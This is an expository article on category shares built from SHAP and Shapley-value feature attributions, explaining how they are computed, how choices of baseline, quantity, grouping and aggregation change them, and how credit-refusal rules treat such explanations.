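# Category shares as explanations of machine-learned models, and how they can mislead

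## What is a category share, and how is it computed?

A category share is the percentage of a machine-learned model's behaviour that an analyst credits to one kind of input. A model that forecasts air pollution might use twenty weather readings and ten emission figures. If the weather readings together account for 60% of the total effect on its forecasts, weather has a share of 60% and emissions have 40%, which makes weather the dominant category.

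Applied papers often make claims about which kind of input matters most. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) reports that income and education are the dominant group of factors in a model of US broadband adoption. *Predicting Audio Popularity* (El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that metadata, such as tags and category labels, predict the popularity of online audio better than acoustic measurements do. *Interpretable machine learning for predicting splitting strength of asphalt concrete* (Xing, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes a pie chart of the influences on a model's strength estimates, with a percentage on each slice.

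The audio claim is based on comparing separate models, not on percentages. El Hadi and colleagues trained a model on each set of features, using recordings from the sharing site Freesound, and compared their F1 scores (a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1). For music, metadata scored 0.74 on download counts, against 0.66 for the site's own acoustic descriptors. On user ratings, the descriptors scored higher, 0.64 to 0.51. Sound effects showed the same reversal, so the paper's summary that metadata are "consistently" the most informative holds only for downloads. These scores also aren't parts of a total, since the acoustic descriptors may predict much of what metadata can predict. A category share is a stronger claim because it comes from splitting one total into parts that sum to 100%, which requires a rule for splitting.

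### Models, features and attributions

A trained model is a formula with many constants, which a computer has adjusted so that the outputs come close to the right answers on past cases. A feature is one input to the formula, such as a temperature, a word or a video frame. An attribution is a number for how much of the model's output or performance is credited to one feature or category.

Attributions are easy to compute for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The natural credit for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If each extra metre per second of wind lowers a pollution forecast by 2 units, and today's wind is 1.5 metres per second above average, wind gets −3 units. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP method and derived this product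 as its linear case for independent features.

Most of the models in the papers above are not linear. A common type, the gradient-boosted tree model, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and has no single constant that gives wind's effect. Wind's effect on the forecast depends on the values of the other features, so the credit wind receives depends on which features the analyst has already included when adding wind.

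Game theory had met this problem decades earlier. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide joint winnings among players who earn different amounts in different teams. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day, and which has to decide what to pay each of them. In a machine-learned model the features take the place of the employees. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

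$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the value of *S*. The term in square brackets is the amount that feature *i* adds when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The whole expression is therefore the average change in value when feature *i* is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

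To illustrate the averaging, suppose a model forecasts a town's fine-particle pollution from wind, humidity and the emissions of a factory to the east. With all three features absent, the forecast is 20 units. Adding only today's wind, which blows from the east, raises it to 21. Adding only today's emissions leaves it at 20, because in typical wind the smoke goes elsewhere. Adding both raises it to 23. Humidity lowers the forecast by 1 regardless of which other features are present, so the full forecast is 22.

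Three features can be introduced in six orders. Wind adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before emissions and 3 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, +2. Emissions add nothing when they come before wind and 2 when they come after, so their Shapley value is +1. Humidity's is −1.

These attributions sum to 2, the gap between the forecast of 22 and the starting point of 20. The Shapley values of all features always add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. This is called the efficiency property, though Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. In the version that *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) sets out, the baseline prediction is the model's average output over its training data. Efficiency makes it possible to describe attributions as "parts of a total", since nothing is left over or counted twice.

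Shapley values have three further properties. Two features that add the same amount to every possible set get equal credit (symmetry). A feature that never adds anything gets zero (the null player property). If the quantity to be divided is the sum of two quantities, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for the two (additivity). No other rule has all four properties. This uniqueness is the main reason the method is well regarded, but it holds only for a given *v*, and the theorem gives no guidance on how to choose *v*.

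### The value function and the baseline

The rule *v*, called the value function, assigns a worth to every set of features on the assumption that the other features are absent. A company can observe its profit on a day when someone stays at home, but a model needs a number in every input slot, so the analyst has to decide what to put in the slots of the absent features.

Chen and colleagues describe filling the empty slots from a single reference input, such as all zeros or the average of each feature. Another option is to fill them repeatedly with values from the data and average the resulting predictions. The reference input, or set of inputs, is called the baseline. Lundberg and Lee defined the worth of a set of features as the model's expected prediction when only those features are known, so their calculation starts at the average prediction and ends at the actual one. SHAP now refers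 to a family of methods and software that estimate Shapley values for model predictions, and these methods differ in how they fill the slots.

### The usual recipe

A Shapley value of this kind explains one prediction. To describe a whole model, an analyst has to combine many of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) made that practical for tree models with an algorithm that computes the values quickly and exactly, and it promoted the idea of building a picture of the model from many single-prediction explanations. The usual route from there to category shares has five steps:

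1. Compute the attribution of every feature in every case.
2. Drop the minus signs, that is, take absolute values.
3. Average each feature's absolute attributions over the cases.
4. Add up these averages within each category.
5. Divide each category's sum by the total over all categories.

Take the pollution forecast above as case 1. On another day, case 2, the wind blows the other way and emissions are high.

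| | Wind | Humidity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Case 2 | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| Average absolute value | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Wind and humidity form the weather category, which has a total of 2 + 1 = 3. Emissions have 2, so the total for both categories is 5. Weather's share is 3/5, or 60%, and the emissions share is 2/5, or 40%.

Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. With the signs left in, wind would average zero over the two days, although it moved the forecast by 2 units on both. *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (2026) points out that absolute values also remove direction, so a share of 60% does not show whether weather raised or lowered the forecasts. Efficiency is also lost. Both forecasts lie 2 units above the baseline, but the total in the denominator is 5, so "60% of the effect"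 means 60% of all the movement, upward and downward, not 60% of the forecast.

*Climate-stratified assessment of PM2.5 using machine learning* (Utsho, Fahim and Samsudin, 2026) computes category shares this way from eight features and real pollution data. For the subtropics, latitude has an average absolute SHAP value of 8.22 and longitude 4.46, for a geography total of 12.68. The four weather features total 5.53, and month and year total 1.92. Dividing each by the overall total of 20.13 gives geography 63.0%, weather 27.5% and time 9.6%. The paper's subtitle, "Geographic controls dominate meteorological factors", presents this comparison as a finding.

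In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) wrote the method as a single formula and applied it to a very different problem, predicting whether a computing job that has been given processors will ever become ready to run. Using 20,000 records, they calculated category shares of 38.3% for the job's profile (its type, model type, priority and whether it serves generative AI), 25.6% for its declared duration, 18.3% for the processor model, 11.1% for scheduling conditions and 6.8% for the size of the request. They warn that a sum over more features tends to be larger, and that the profile group contains four features while duration is only one.

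Each slice of the asphalt pie chart is a single feature, but Xing and colleagues also sort their fourteen features into three groups: properties of the asphalt, properties of the aggregate (the stones and the gaps between them) and properties of any added fibres. Adding up the slices in each group gives the category shares, which for their most accurate model are 48% for aggregate, 38% for asphalt and 14% for fibre. They trained five other models on the same data. Aggregate has the largest share in four of them and ties with asphalt at 40% in the fifth, a neural network.

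### Why people want such summaries

The simplest reason to use category shares is that a few numbers are easier to take in than hundreds. In the user study reported in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts consistently skipped the detailed attribution breakdowns and went straight to the final recommendation. A reviewer with no background in SHAP could not follow the section that explained the values.

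Categories also match the way specialists already talk. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) give the example of a house-price model. Telling a buyer that location raised the estimate is much more useful than giving separate figures for the distances to the nearest shop, bus stop and gym. Air-quality researchers likewise think in terms of traffic and weather. For sites across London, *Leveraging Remote Traffic Data for Local Air Pollutant Estimation* (2026) gives percentages for traffic, weather, time and readings from neighbouring stations.

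Grouping can also make shares more consistent between models. In the asphalt study, the proportion of stones that pass a 4.75-millimetre sieve has a 23% share in the most accurate model and a 1% share in XGBoost, a tree model. The proportion that pass a 9.5-millimetre sieve goes the other way, from 12% to 33%. Together, the sieve measurements have a 35% share in the first model and 34% in XGBoost, even though their separate slices in the pie charts make the models look very different. Jullum and colleagues point out more generally that when features depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution is spread over many small Shapley values, and its size is hard to see until someone combines them.

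Analysts also group features to reduce computation. The Shapley formula has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each of *n* features, so replacing fifty features with five categories cuts the number of terms for each from over 500 trillion to 16. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) offers grouping partly for this reason. But grouping reduces the computation only if the analyst treats each category as a single player from the start. The five-step recipe computes a value for every feature before adding them up, so it doesn't reduce the computation. It is practical mainly because fast algorithms exist for particular types of model.

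Finally, percentages are convenient inputs to decisions. *Environmental Drivers of Respiratory Disease* (2026) split the environmental part of its model's SHAP total into 80.1% for air quality, 15.6% for forest risk and 4.3% for fire risk. It then based the weights in a health-risk index on this split, instead of giving each category a weight of one third. A description of the model thus became part of a policy tool, and anything that affected the percentages also affects the index.

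### Choices behind the percentages

Quite a lot goes into them. Someone who sees only "weather 60%, emissions 40%" cannot tell how the analyst settled any of the following.

- The recipe divides up movements of the prediction, but an analyst could ask about accuracy instead. Zhang and Liao did both. Job profile has the largest SHAP share, yet removing the declared duration costs their model about twice as much accuracy as removing the whole job profile.
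- The average runs over some set of cases. Of the 296 asphalt samples, 241 contain no fibre, so fibre's share in the pie chart mostly reflects what the model does with mixtures that have none.
- Absent features need stand-in values. Chen and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline heavily influences the attributions and that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear.
- Adding within categories before taking absolute values, or scoring each category as one unit, can produce different percentages from the same model and data.
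- Someone has to draw the category lines, and Jullum and colleagues say there is "no gold standard" for doing so. They suggest explaining the same predictions under several groupings. *Enhanced forecasting of bird nocturnal migration intensity* does roughly that, sorting its weather features once by type (wind, temperature, humidity and so on) and once by whether they describe local or large-scale conditions, on the day itself or in the three days before.
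- The shares belong to one trained model. Across the six asphalt models, which all learned from the same samples, the aggregate share runs from 39% to 48% and the fibre share from 14% to 26%.

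## What quantity is being shared out, and over which cases?

Zhang and Liao's two rankings of job profile and declared duration do not contradict each other, because one divides up movement in the predictions and the other measures accuracy. Researchers report both kinds of result as "feature importance". Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, define the term as a ranking by contribution to a model's "predictions or performance", which are two different totals. Sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that engineers use to study simulations, divides up a third total, the variance of the output.

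### Movement, accuracy and variance

The five-step recipe divides up movement. For a category *C* and *m* cases, the amount it credits to the category is

$$M_C=\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

where $\phi_i(x^{(k)})$ is the SHAP value of feature *i* in case *k*. The right answers appear nowhere in this formula. A model that is wrong in every case still has category shares, and they look no different from those of a good model.

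Measures of accuracy do require the right answers. They start from a loss *L*, the average size of the model's errors, such as the average squared error. There are three common ways to credit a category with part of *L*.

- Permutation importance is the rise in loss when the analyst shuffles the category's values among the cases, $P_C=L(C\text{ shuffled})-L(\text{intact})$. To score weather as a unit, the analyst gives each day the complete weather readings of some other day. Flora and colleagues also describe a forward version, which starts with everything shuffled and restores features one at a time.
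- Loss-based Shapley values use the formula from game theory with a different value function, $v(S)=L(\varnothing)-L(S)$. Here *L*(*S*) is the loss when the model knows only the features in *S* and averages its output over possible values of the rest. The best-known version has the name SAGE.
- Refitting means training a second model without the category and comparing the two, $R_C=L(f_{-C})-L(f)$. When the analyst leaves out a single feature, statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

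Variance is the average squared distance of the model's outputs from their mean. Like movement, it ignores the right answers. Two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol express a category's part of it as a fraction:

$$V_C=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_C]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}\qquad T_C=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-C})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

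The group Sobol index $V_C$ is the fraction of the variance that category *C* explains on its own. The total index $T_C$ is the fraction that remains when everything except *C* is known, so it also includes interactions involving *C*. Shapley effects are Shapley values with $v(S)=\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])$, and they always add up to the whole variance. All three are simplest to interpret when categories are independent, since correlated categories explain some of the same variance.

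A small example shows how much these totals can differ. Suppose a town's pollution averages 20 units. High emissions raise it by 3 and low emissions lower it by 3, while still air raises it by 2 and wind lowers it by 2. A model was trained on an unusual year in which the weather mattered twice as much, so it adds 4 for still air and subtracts 4 for wind. An analyst tests it on four ordinary days.

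| Emissions | Weather | Actual pollution | Forecast | Forecast without weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Windy | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Low | Still | 19 | 21 | 17 |
| High | Windy | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| High | Still | 25 | 27 | 23 |

Weather moves every forecast by 4 units and emissions move it by 3, so weather's share of the movement is 57%. But the forecast is off by exactly 2 units every day with or without weather, because including weather moves it from 2 units on one side of the true value to 2 units on the other.

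| Quantity divided | Weather | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Movement (mean absolute SHAP) | 57% | 43% |
| Variance (Sobol indices, Shapley effects) | 64% | 36% |
| Accuracy (permutation importance) | 47% | 53% |
| Accuracy (loss-based Shapley values) | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy (refitting) | 0% | 100% |

Variance favours weather more than movement does because it squares the effects, so the ratio of 4 to 3 becomes 16 to 9.

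The two accuracy results for weather, 47% and 0%, come from different ways of removing it. Shuffling makes the model react to the wrong day's weather, which raises the average squared error from 4 to 20. Averaging over the weather, or training a new model without it, removes the reaction altogether, and the error stays at 4. Permutation importance therefore measures how much a finished model relies on a category being correct, not how much the category improves the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for weather data should look at the error after refitting the model without it.

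Accuracy shares also depend on the data used to measure the loss. In the unusual year that the model was trained on, its forecasts were perfect, and the loss-based Shapley shares are 64% for weather and 36% for emissions. On the four ordinary days, weather's share is zero. If the model had tripled the true effect of weather, weather would have made the forecasts worse, and its Shapley value would be −12, against +9 for emissions. These values sum to −3, and percentages of that total are meaningless, so accuracy results of this kind are better reported as plain numbers.

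Sobol indices can fail to add up in a different way. Suppose the model adds another 5 units when emissions are high in still air or low in wind, and subtracts 5 otherwise. This interaction accounts for half of the variance. The group Sobol indices are then 32% for weather and 18% for emissions, which leaves half of the variance unassigned. The total indices are 82% and 68%, because both include the interaction. Shapley effects split the interaction equally and give 57% and 43%.

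Measures often disagree in practice. Flora and colleagues compared feature rankings for models that predict severe storms and freezing roads. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but gave the same rank to only two or three of them. The choice of total explains only part of this disagreement, because the methods also differ in other ways. Flora and colleagues regard some disagreement as normal because the methods are meant for different tasks, just as forecasters use several scores to judge a forecast.

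### Can a category with a small share be dropped?

Analysts often discard a feature because its average SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsound, even when the average is exactly zero. In the paper's counterexample, the values of two features all lie on a ring when plotted against each other. The model's output on the ring depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it.

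This can happen because the usual version of SHAP draws its stand-in values independently of the known features. It therefore uses the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as points in the middle of the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the outputs at those points to cancel the feature's real effect.

The cancelling is easier to see in a smaller example, in which a model forecasts pollution from wind and frost. The data contain equal numbers of three kinds of day: east wind without frost, west wind without frost, and calm with frost. The model has an output for all six combinations of wind and frost.

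| | No frost | Frost |
|---|---|---|
| East wind | 19 | 25 (never occurs) |
| West wind | 21 | 15 (never occurs) |
| Calm | 20 (never occurs) | 20 |

On a frost-free day with an east wind, the forecast is 19 and the baseline is 20. If wind comes first, the calculation fills in frost from the data, where one day in three has it. The east-wind forecast is 25 with frost and 19 without, which averages to 21 with those weights, so wind adds 1. If wind comes second, frost is already known to be absent. The frost-free forecast averages 20 over the three winds and the actual forecast is 19, so wind adds −1. Wind's SHAP value is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero. The same happens with a west wind and on calm days.

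The wind category therefore has a share of 0% and frost has 100%. But the forecast is 19 on a frost-free day with an east wind and 21 on a frost-free day with a west wind. Anyone who dropped wind because of its share would lose the only feature that distinguishes those two days.

The fix is to include the impossible combinations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of the values that each feature can take on its own. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on the feature. In the example, wind has a SHAP value of +3 for an east wind with frost and −3 for a west wind with frost. Averaging over all six combinations, each weighted by how often independent draws would produce it, gives wind a share of 43%.

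In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, then computes and averages the SHAP values with unmodified SHAP software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure when the average is small but not zero. For a model with *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than *d*²ε. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, with an extra term for sampling error.

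The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. The squared difference between such a model and a constant output of 0.5 is never more than 0.25, so with ten features the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.0025. The bound also applies only to an average over shuffled cases, so a model could still change a lot on real combinations that shuffling rarely produces.

The paper deals with single features, but the bounds add up across a category because the shuffled features are independent. When a whole category is dropped, ε is the sum of its features' averages. Suppose a ten-feature model has a total movement of 0.2. A category with a 5% share then has a sum of 0.01, which gives a useless bound of 1. Its share would have to be below 1.25% for the guarantee to exclude anything, and the analyst would have to compute that share on shuffled data. Published category shares mostly come from averages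 over the original cases, so they give no such guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features. Refitting without the category tests directly whether the model needs it, and can also show that a category with a large share is dispensable, as in the four-day example.

### Other summaries of the same attributions

Averaging attributions is only one way to describe a whole model, even when the attributions are sound. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared the usual mean absolute value with three alternatives. The range is the distance between a feature's highest and lowest attributions. The typical range is the same distance after leaving out the top and bottom 5% of cases. The frequency in the top three is the fraction of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions.

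They applied all four to a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, has a mean absolute value of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain is among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Each feature leads the other by a factor of about 1.7 on one of these two summaries. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have extremely high losses.

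A second model, which predicts the risk of death from health-survey data, shows why the typical range is useful. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white count ranks highly on typical range. The red count's large range may therefore come from a few outliers.

Okeson and colleagues then showed the rankings to seven machine-learning developers, first the usual one alone and then all four. Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed between charts and tried to work out why. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably indicates missing or mistyped values. The developers also became less sure of what the models had learned, and one no longer knew which chart to trust. Several worried about the extra time. Hour-long interviews with seven people can't show that four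 charts lead to better decisions, but the developers were right to be less sure, because the single chart had made the models look simpler than they were.

The capital-gain result matters most for category shares, because a category can dominate the average by having a very large effect on a minority of cases. Suppose an insurer scores 100 drivers. For the 80 with clean records, personal details move the predicted chance of a claim by 3 percentage points and the driving record moves it by 1. For the other 20, personal details move it by 1 point and the record by 12. The average effect is 2.6 points for personal details and 3.2 for the record, so the record gets the largest share, 55%, although it has the larger effect for only 20 of the 100 drivers.

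The order of the last two steps also matters. Analysts usually average over cases and then convert to percentages. If they instead compute percentages for each driver and average those, personal details get 62% and the record gets 38%. The first method gives more weight to drivers whose predictions move a lot, while the second counts every driver equally.

### When the average driver is not the driver in question

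Jullum and colleagues trained a model on 10,302 real insurance records to predict whether a customer had made a claim. The model used 23 features in three categories: personal information, track record and car information. Its average predicted probability of a claim was 27.3%. The researchers then computed grouped Shapley values for four drivers, treating each category as a single unit.

For a single mother of four with two children who drive, personal information raises the prediction most. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a licence revoked within the past seven years, the large increase comes from his track record. For a 60-year-old married doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, his personal information lowers the prediction, his track record raises it, and the car raises it somewhat. For a 50-year-old woman with a minivan and no claims, all three categories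 lower the prediction.

No single set of percentages describes all four people. An average over the whole portfolio might help the insurer decide which data to maintain, but it would not explain why the first driver's premium is high.

### Credit scores and reasons for refusal

The best-known category percentages in consumer finance are those for the FICO score, a number usually between 300 and 850 that US lenders use to judge whether a borrower will repay. FICO (2026) gives approximately 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, 10% for credit mix and 10% for new credit. It calls these the "relative importance" of the categories, which could mean movement, accuracy or variance. They are not portions of a person's points, so a score of 700 does not contain 245 points for payment history.

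FICO explains on the myFICO page *What's in my FICO® Scores?* that the percentages describe the general population and may differ for other credit profiles. It calculates scores differently for people who have not used credit for long. FICO also says that applying for new credit can affect scores more for people with few accounts or a short credit history. With an individual's score, the company supplies separate "score factors", which list what affected that score most, in order.

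US law requires an individual explanation when a lender refuses credit. In a circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024) said that under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, the lender's statement of reasons must be "specific" and indicate the "principal reason(s)". The CFPB also told lenders using artificial intelligence not to pick reasons from a standard checklist if those were not the real ones.

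The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, in a list reproduced in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not dispute the content of any of them, and the duty to give reasons never depended on the circular. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but it still requires specific reasons. The three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

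The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Telling applicants that the lender used a credit report is not enough. If unpaid debts led to the refusal, the notice has to name them. A separate law requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score, but disclosing those does not satisfy the duty to give reasons either. A refusal that cited FICO's population percentages would fall even further short of that duty.

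But individual reasons need a comparison group, and the commentary accepts more than one. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 50 points for payment history and 40 for amounts owed. People who barely passed average 60 and 55, so the larger shortfall is in amounts owed (15 points, versus 10 for payment history). All applicants average 75 and 60, so by that comparison the larger shortfall is in payment history (25 points, versus 20 for amounts owed). The lender could lawfully put either reason first.

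## Does it matter whether features are scored one by one or as a group?

The choice can change which category is dominant. To get a summed share, the analyst scores each feature separately and adds the scores within each category. For a grouped share, the analyst adds or removes all the features in a category together. The results differ partly because the two methods split the credit for interactions differently, and partly because the summed method usually adds absolute values, so opposite effects within a category don't cancel.

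### Credit for interactions

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approve) if an application contains all ten required documents, nine for income and one for identity, and 0 otherwise. If the documents arrive one at a time in random order, only the last one changes the output. Each document is last in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10. The income category therefore has a summed share of 90%. If the documents instead arrive in two envelopes, one for each category, each envelope is last half the time, so income and identity each have a grouped share of 50%.

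If the output is 1 only when *n* features of category A and one feature of category B are all present, A's share is *n*/(*n*+1) when features are scored one by one and summed, and 1/2 when each category is scored as a group. With 99 features in A, the shares are 99% and 50%.

Both calculations apply Shapley's formula correctly, but one treats the documents as players and the other treats the categories as players. Under the symmetry property, equal players get equal credit. The documents are all equally indispensable, and so are the two categories, but no single set of shares can give equal credit to both the documents and the categories. Summed shares therefore depend on how many features each category has, while grouped shares depend on how many categories there are. For example, sorting the income documents into two categories would cut identity's grouped share to a third.

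Jullum and colleagues use the name groupShapley for the ordinary Shapley formula with categories in place of features. The value of a set of categories is the expected prediction when every feature in those categories has its actual value.

They prove that summing and grouping give identical results under two conditions:

- The model is additive across categories, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_{G_i})$, where $x_{G_i}$ stands for the features in category $G_i$. Features may interact within a category but not across categories.
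- The categories are statistically independent. Features may be correlated within a category, but knowing one category's features gives no information about another's.

Under these conditions, adding a category changes the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else the analyst knows, so the order doesn't matter. Both methods then assign the category its own term $f_i$ minus that term's average.

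The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues say that real problems rarely meet them. They see no reason to prefer summing feature scores, because it takes longer to compute and does not in general give proper Shapley values for the categories. That is fair if readers only want to know about categories, but feature scores also show which features within a category contribute most.

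### Which interactions make a difference?

In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) worked out when the two methods give different results. They use Shapley values to divide up accuracy, but the algebra holds for any value function. They write the worth of a set of features as the sum of the features' separate effects, pair interactions, three-way interactions and so on. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved, so a feature gets half of every pair interaction it belongs to and a third of every three-way interaction. Grouped scoring instead splits each interaction equally among the categories involved.

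| Features in the interaction | A's part when summed | A's part when grouped |
|---|---|---|
| One from A, one from B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two from A, one from B | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Two from A, two from B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nine from A, one from B | 9/10 | 1/2 |

Pair interactions make no difference at all. The gap comes from interactions of three or more features to which the categories supply unequal numbers. Au and colleagues call the gap the remainder,

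$$R=\phi(G)-\sum_{i\in G}\phi(x_i)$$

and suggest using it to measure how strongly a model has learned higher-order interactions across categories. A large remainder is good evidence of such interactions in the value function. A remainder of zero is weak evidence against them, since an interaction with two features from each category leaves no trace. An interaction with two features from A and one from B can also offset an equal one with one from A and two from B.

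Correlation can produce the same kind of gap in a model that has no interactions. Suppose three features are exact copies of one another, two in category A and one in B, and the model outputs their average. Jullum and colleagues use a value function that fills in absent features with values consistent with the known ones. With that function, knowing any one copy reveals the prediction, so whichever comes first gets all the credit. The value function behaves as if the features interacted, because the second copy adds nothing once the first is known. Each copy gets a third of the credit on average, which gives A a summed share of 67% and a grouped share of 50%.

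They used simulations to measure both causes. They drew ten features from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9 between every pair. They divided the features into categories twice, first into sets of four, four and two, and then into five pairs. For 100 test cases, they computed the summed and grouped values and averaged the absolute difference between them over the categories. They scaled each model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

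One family of models was linear, with either no interactions, pair interactions within categories, or pair interactions across categories. In all three versions, the gap grew with the correlation. Interactions across categories did not widen it, as the algebra of Au and colleagues implies for pairs. The gap was larger with three categories than with five, and Jullum and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the larger number of features in each category.

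The other family added up cosines of the features and used more complicated pair interactions of the form *ab* + *ab*² + *a*²*b*. These models behaved much like the linear ones when no interactions crossed categories. When some did, the gap was already large at zero correlation and did not grow as correlation increased. Jullum and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear interactions, but the true gap at zero correlation should be zero, because every interaction in the model involves exactly two features and both methods split such an interaction in half when features are independent. The researchers estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may explain the result.

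The last experiment fixed the correlation within categories at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between categories. When the correlation between categories was small, the gap between the two methods was also small, despite the strong correlation within categories. With three categories, any increase in the correlation between them widened the gap, while with five pairs only a strong correlation did. Putting correlated features into the same category therefore brings the two methods closer together, although the independence condition concerns only features in different categories.

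### Owen values

A method named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen combines the two approaches. It first divides the credit among categories, as a grouped share does, and then divides each category's credit among its features. In the loan example, income and identity get 1/2 each, and each of the nine income documents gets 1/18. The feature scores in each category therefore add up to that category's grouped value.

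The SHAP software has a "partition" method that computes Owen values on a tree of nested groups. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, explain how it scores an image. The tree splits the image into halves, each half into quarters, and so on. The score of one half is the average of two differences:

- the output with only that half present, minus the output with nothing present;
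- the output with everything present, minus the output with that half removed.

Scoring a quarter of the image requires four differences, because the neighbouring quarter and the whole opposite half can each be present or absent. The method never tests cases in which the opposite half is only partly present, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of image elements, whereas the full Shapley formula needs exponentially more.

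The drawback is that the result depends on the tree. Suppose an output is 1 only when categories A, B and C are all present, so each has a grouped share of one third. If the tree first separates A from the other two, A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each. For tabular data, the software builds the tree with a clustering algorithm. For images, it splits the image by position alone, so Krell and colleagues warn that the tree may not follow the correlations in the data. Adding up the software's Owen values by category therefore does not generally reproduce the grouped shares.

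### Absolute values and cancellation

Adding attributions before taking absolute values can give different shares from taking absolute values first, even when every attribution stays the same. In the pollution example, wind, humidity and emissions had attributions of +2, −1 and +1 in the first case, and −2, +1 and +3 in the second.

If the analyst first adds the contributions within each category, weather contributes +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, because humidity cancels half of wind's effect each time. Weather's average absolute value is then 1 instead of 3, while emissions still average 2. If the analyst also keeps the signs when averaging across cases, weather averages zero.

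| Procedure | Weather | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values first, then add within categories | 60% | 40% |
| Add within categories, then absolute values | 33% | 67% |
| Average the signed values | 0% | 100% |

The first row includes all the movement that single features cause, even when another feature in the category undoes it. The second includes only the category's net movement. Scoring weather as one unit in the first case also gives +1, since the only interaction there is between wind and emissions, and pair interactions don't matter. The second row is the better measure of how far weather moves the forecast. The first is more useful for checking how strongly the model reacts to each instrument, since a faulty humidity reading would no longer offset the wind.

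The third row is rarely useful. Because of efficiency, the signed totals equal the gaps between the predictions and the baseline. When the baseline is the average prediction over a dataset, those gaps sum to zero over that dataset, so the percentages would have a denominator of zero. The denominator is nonzero in the example only because both forecasts are above the baseline.

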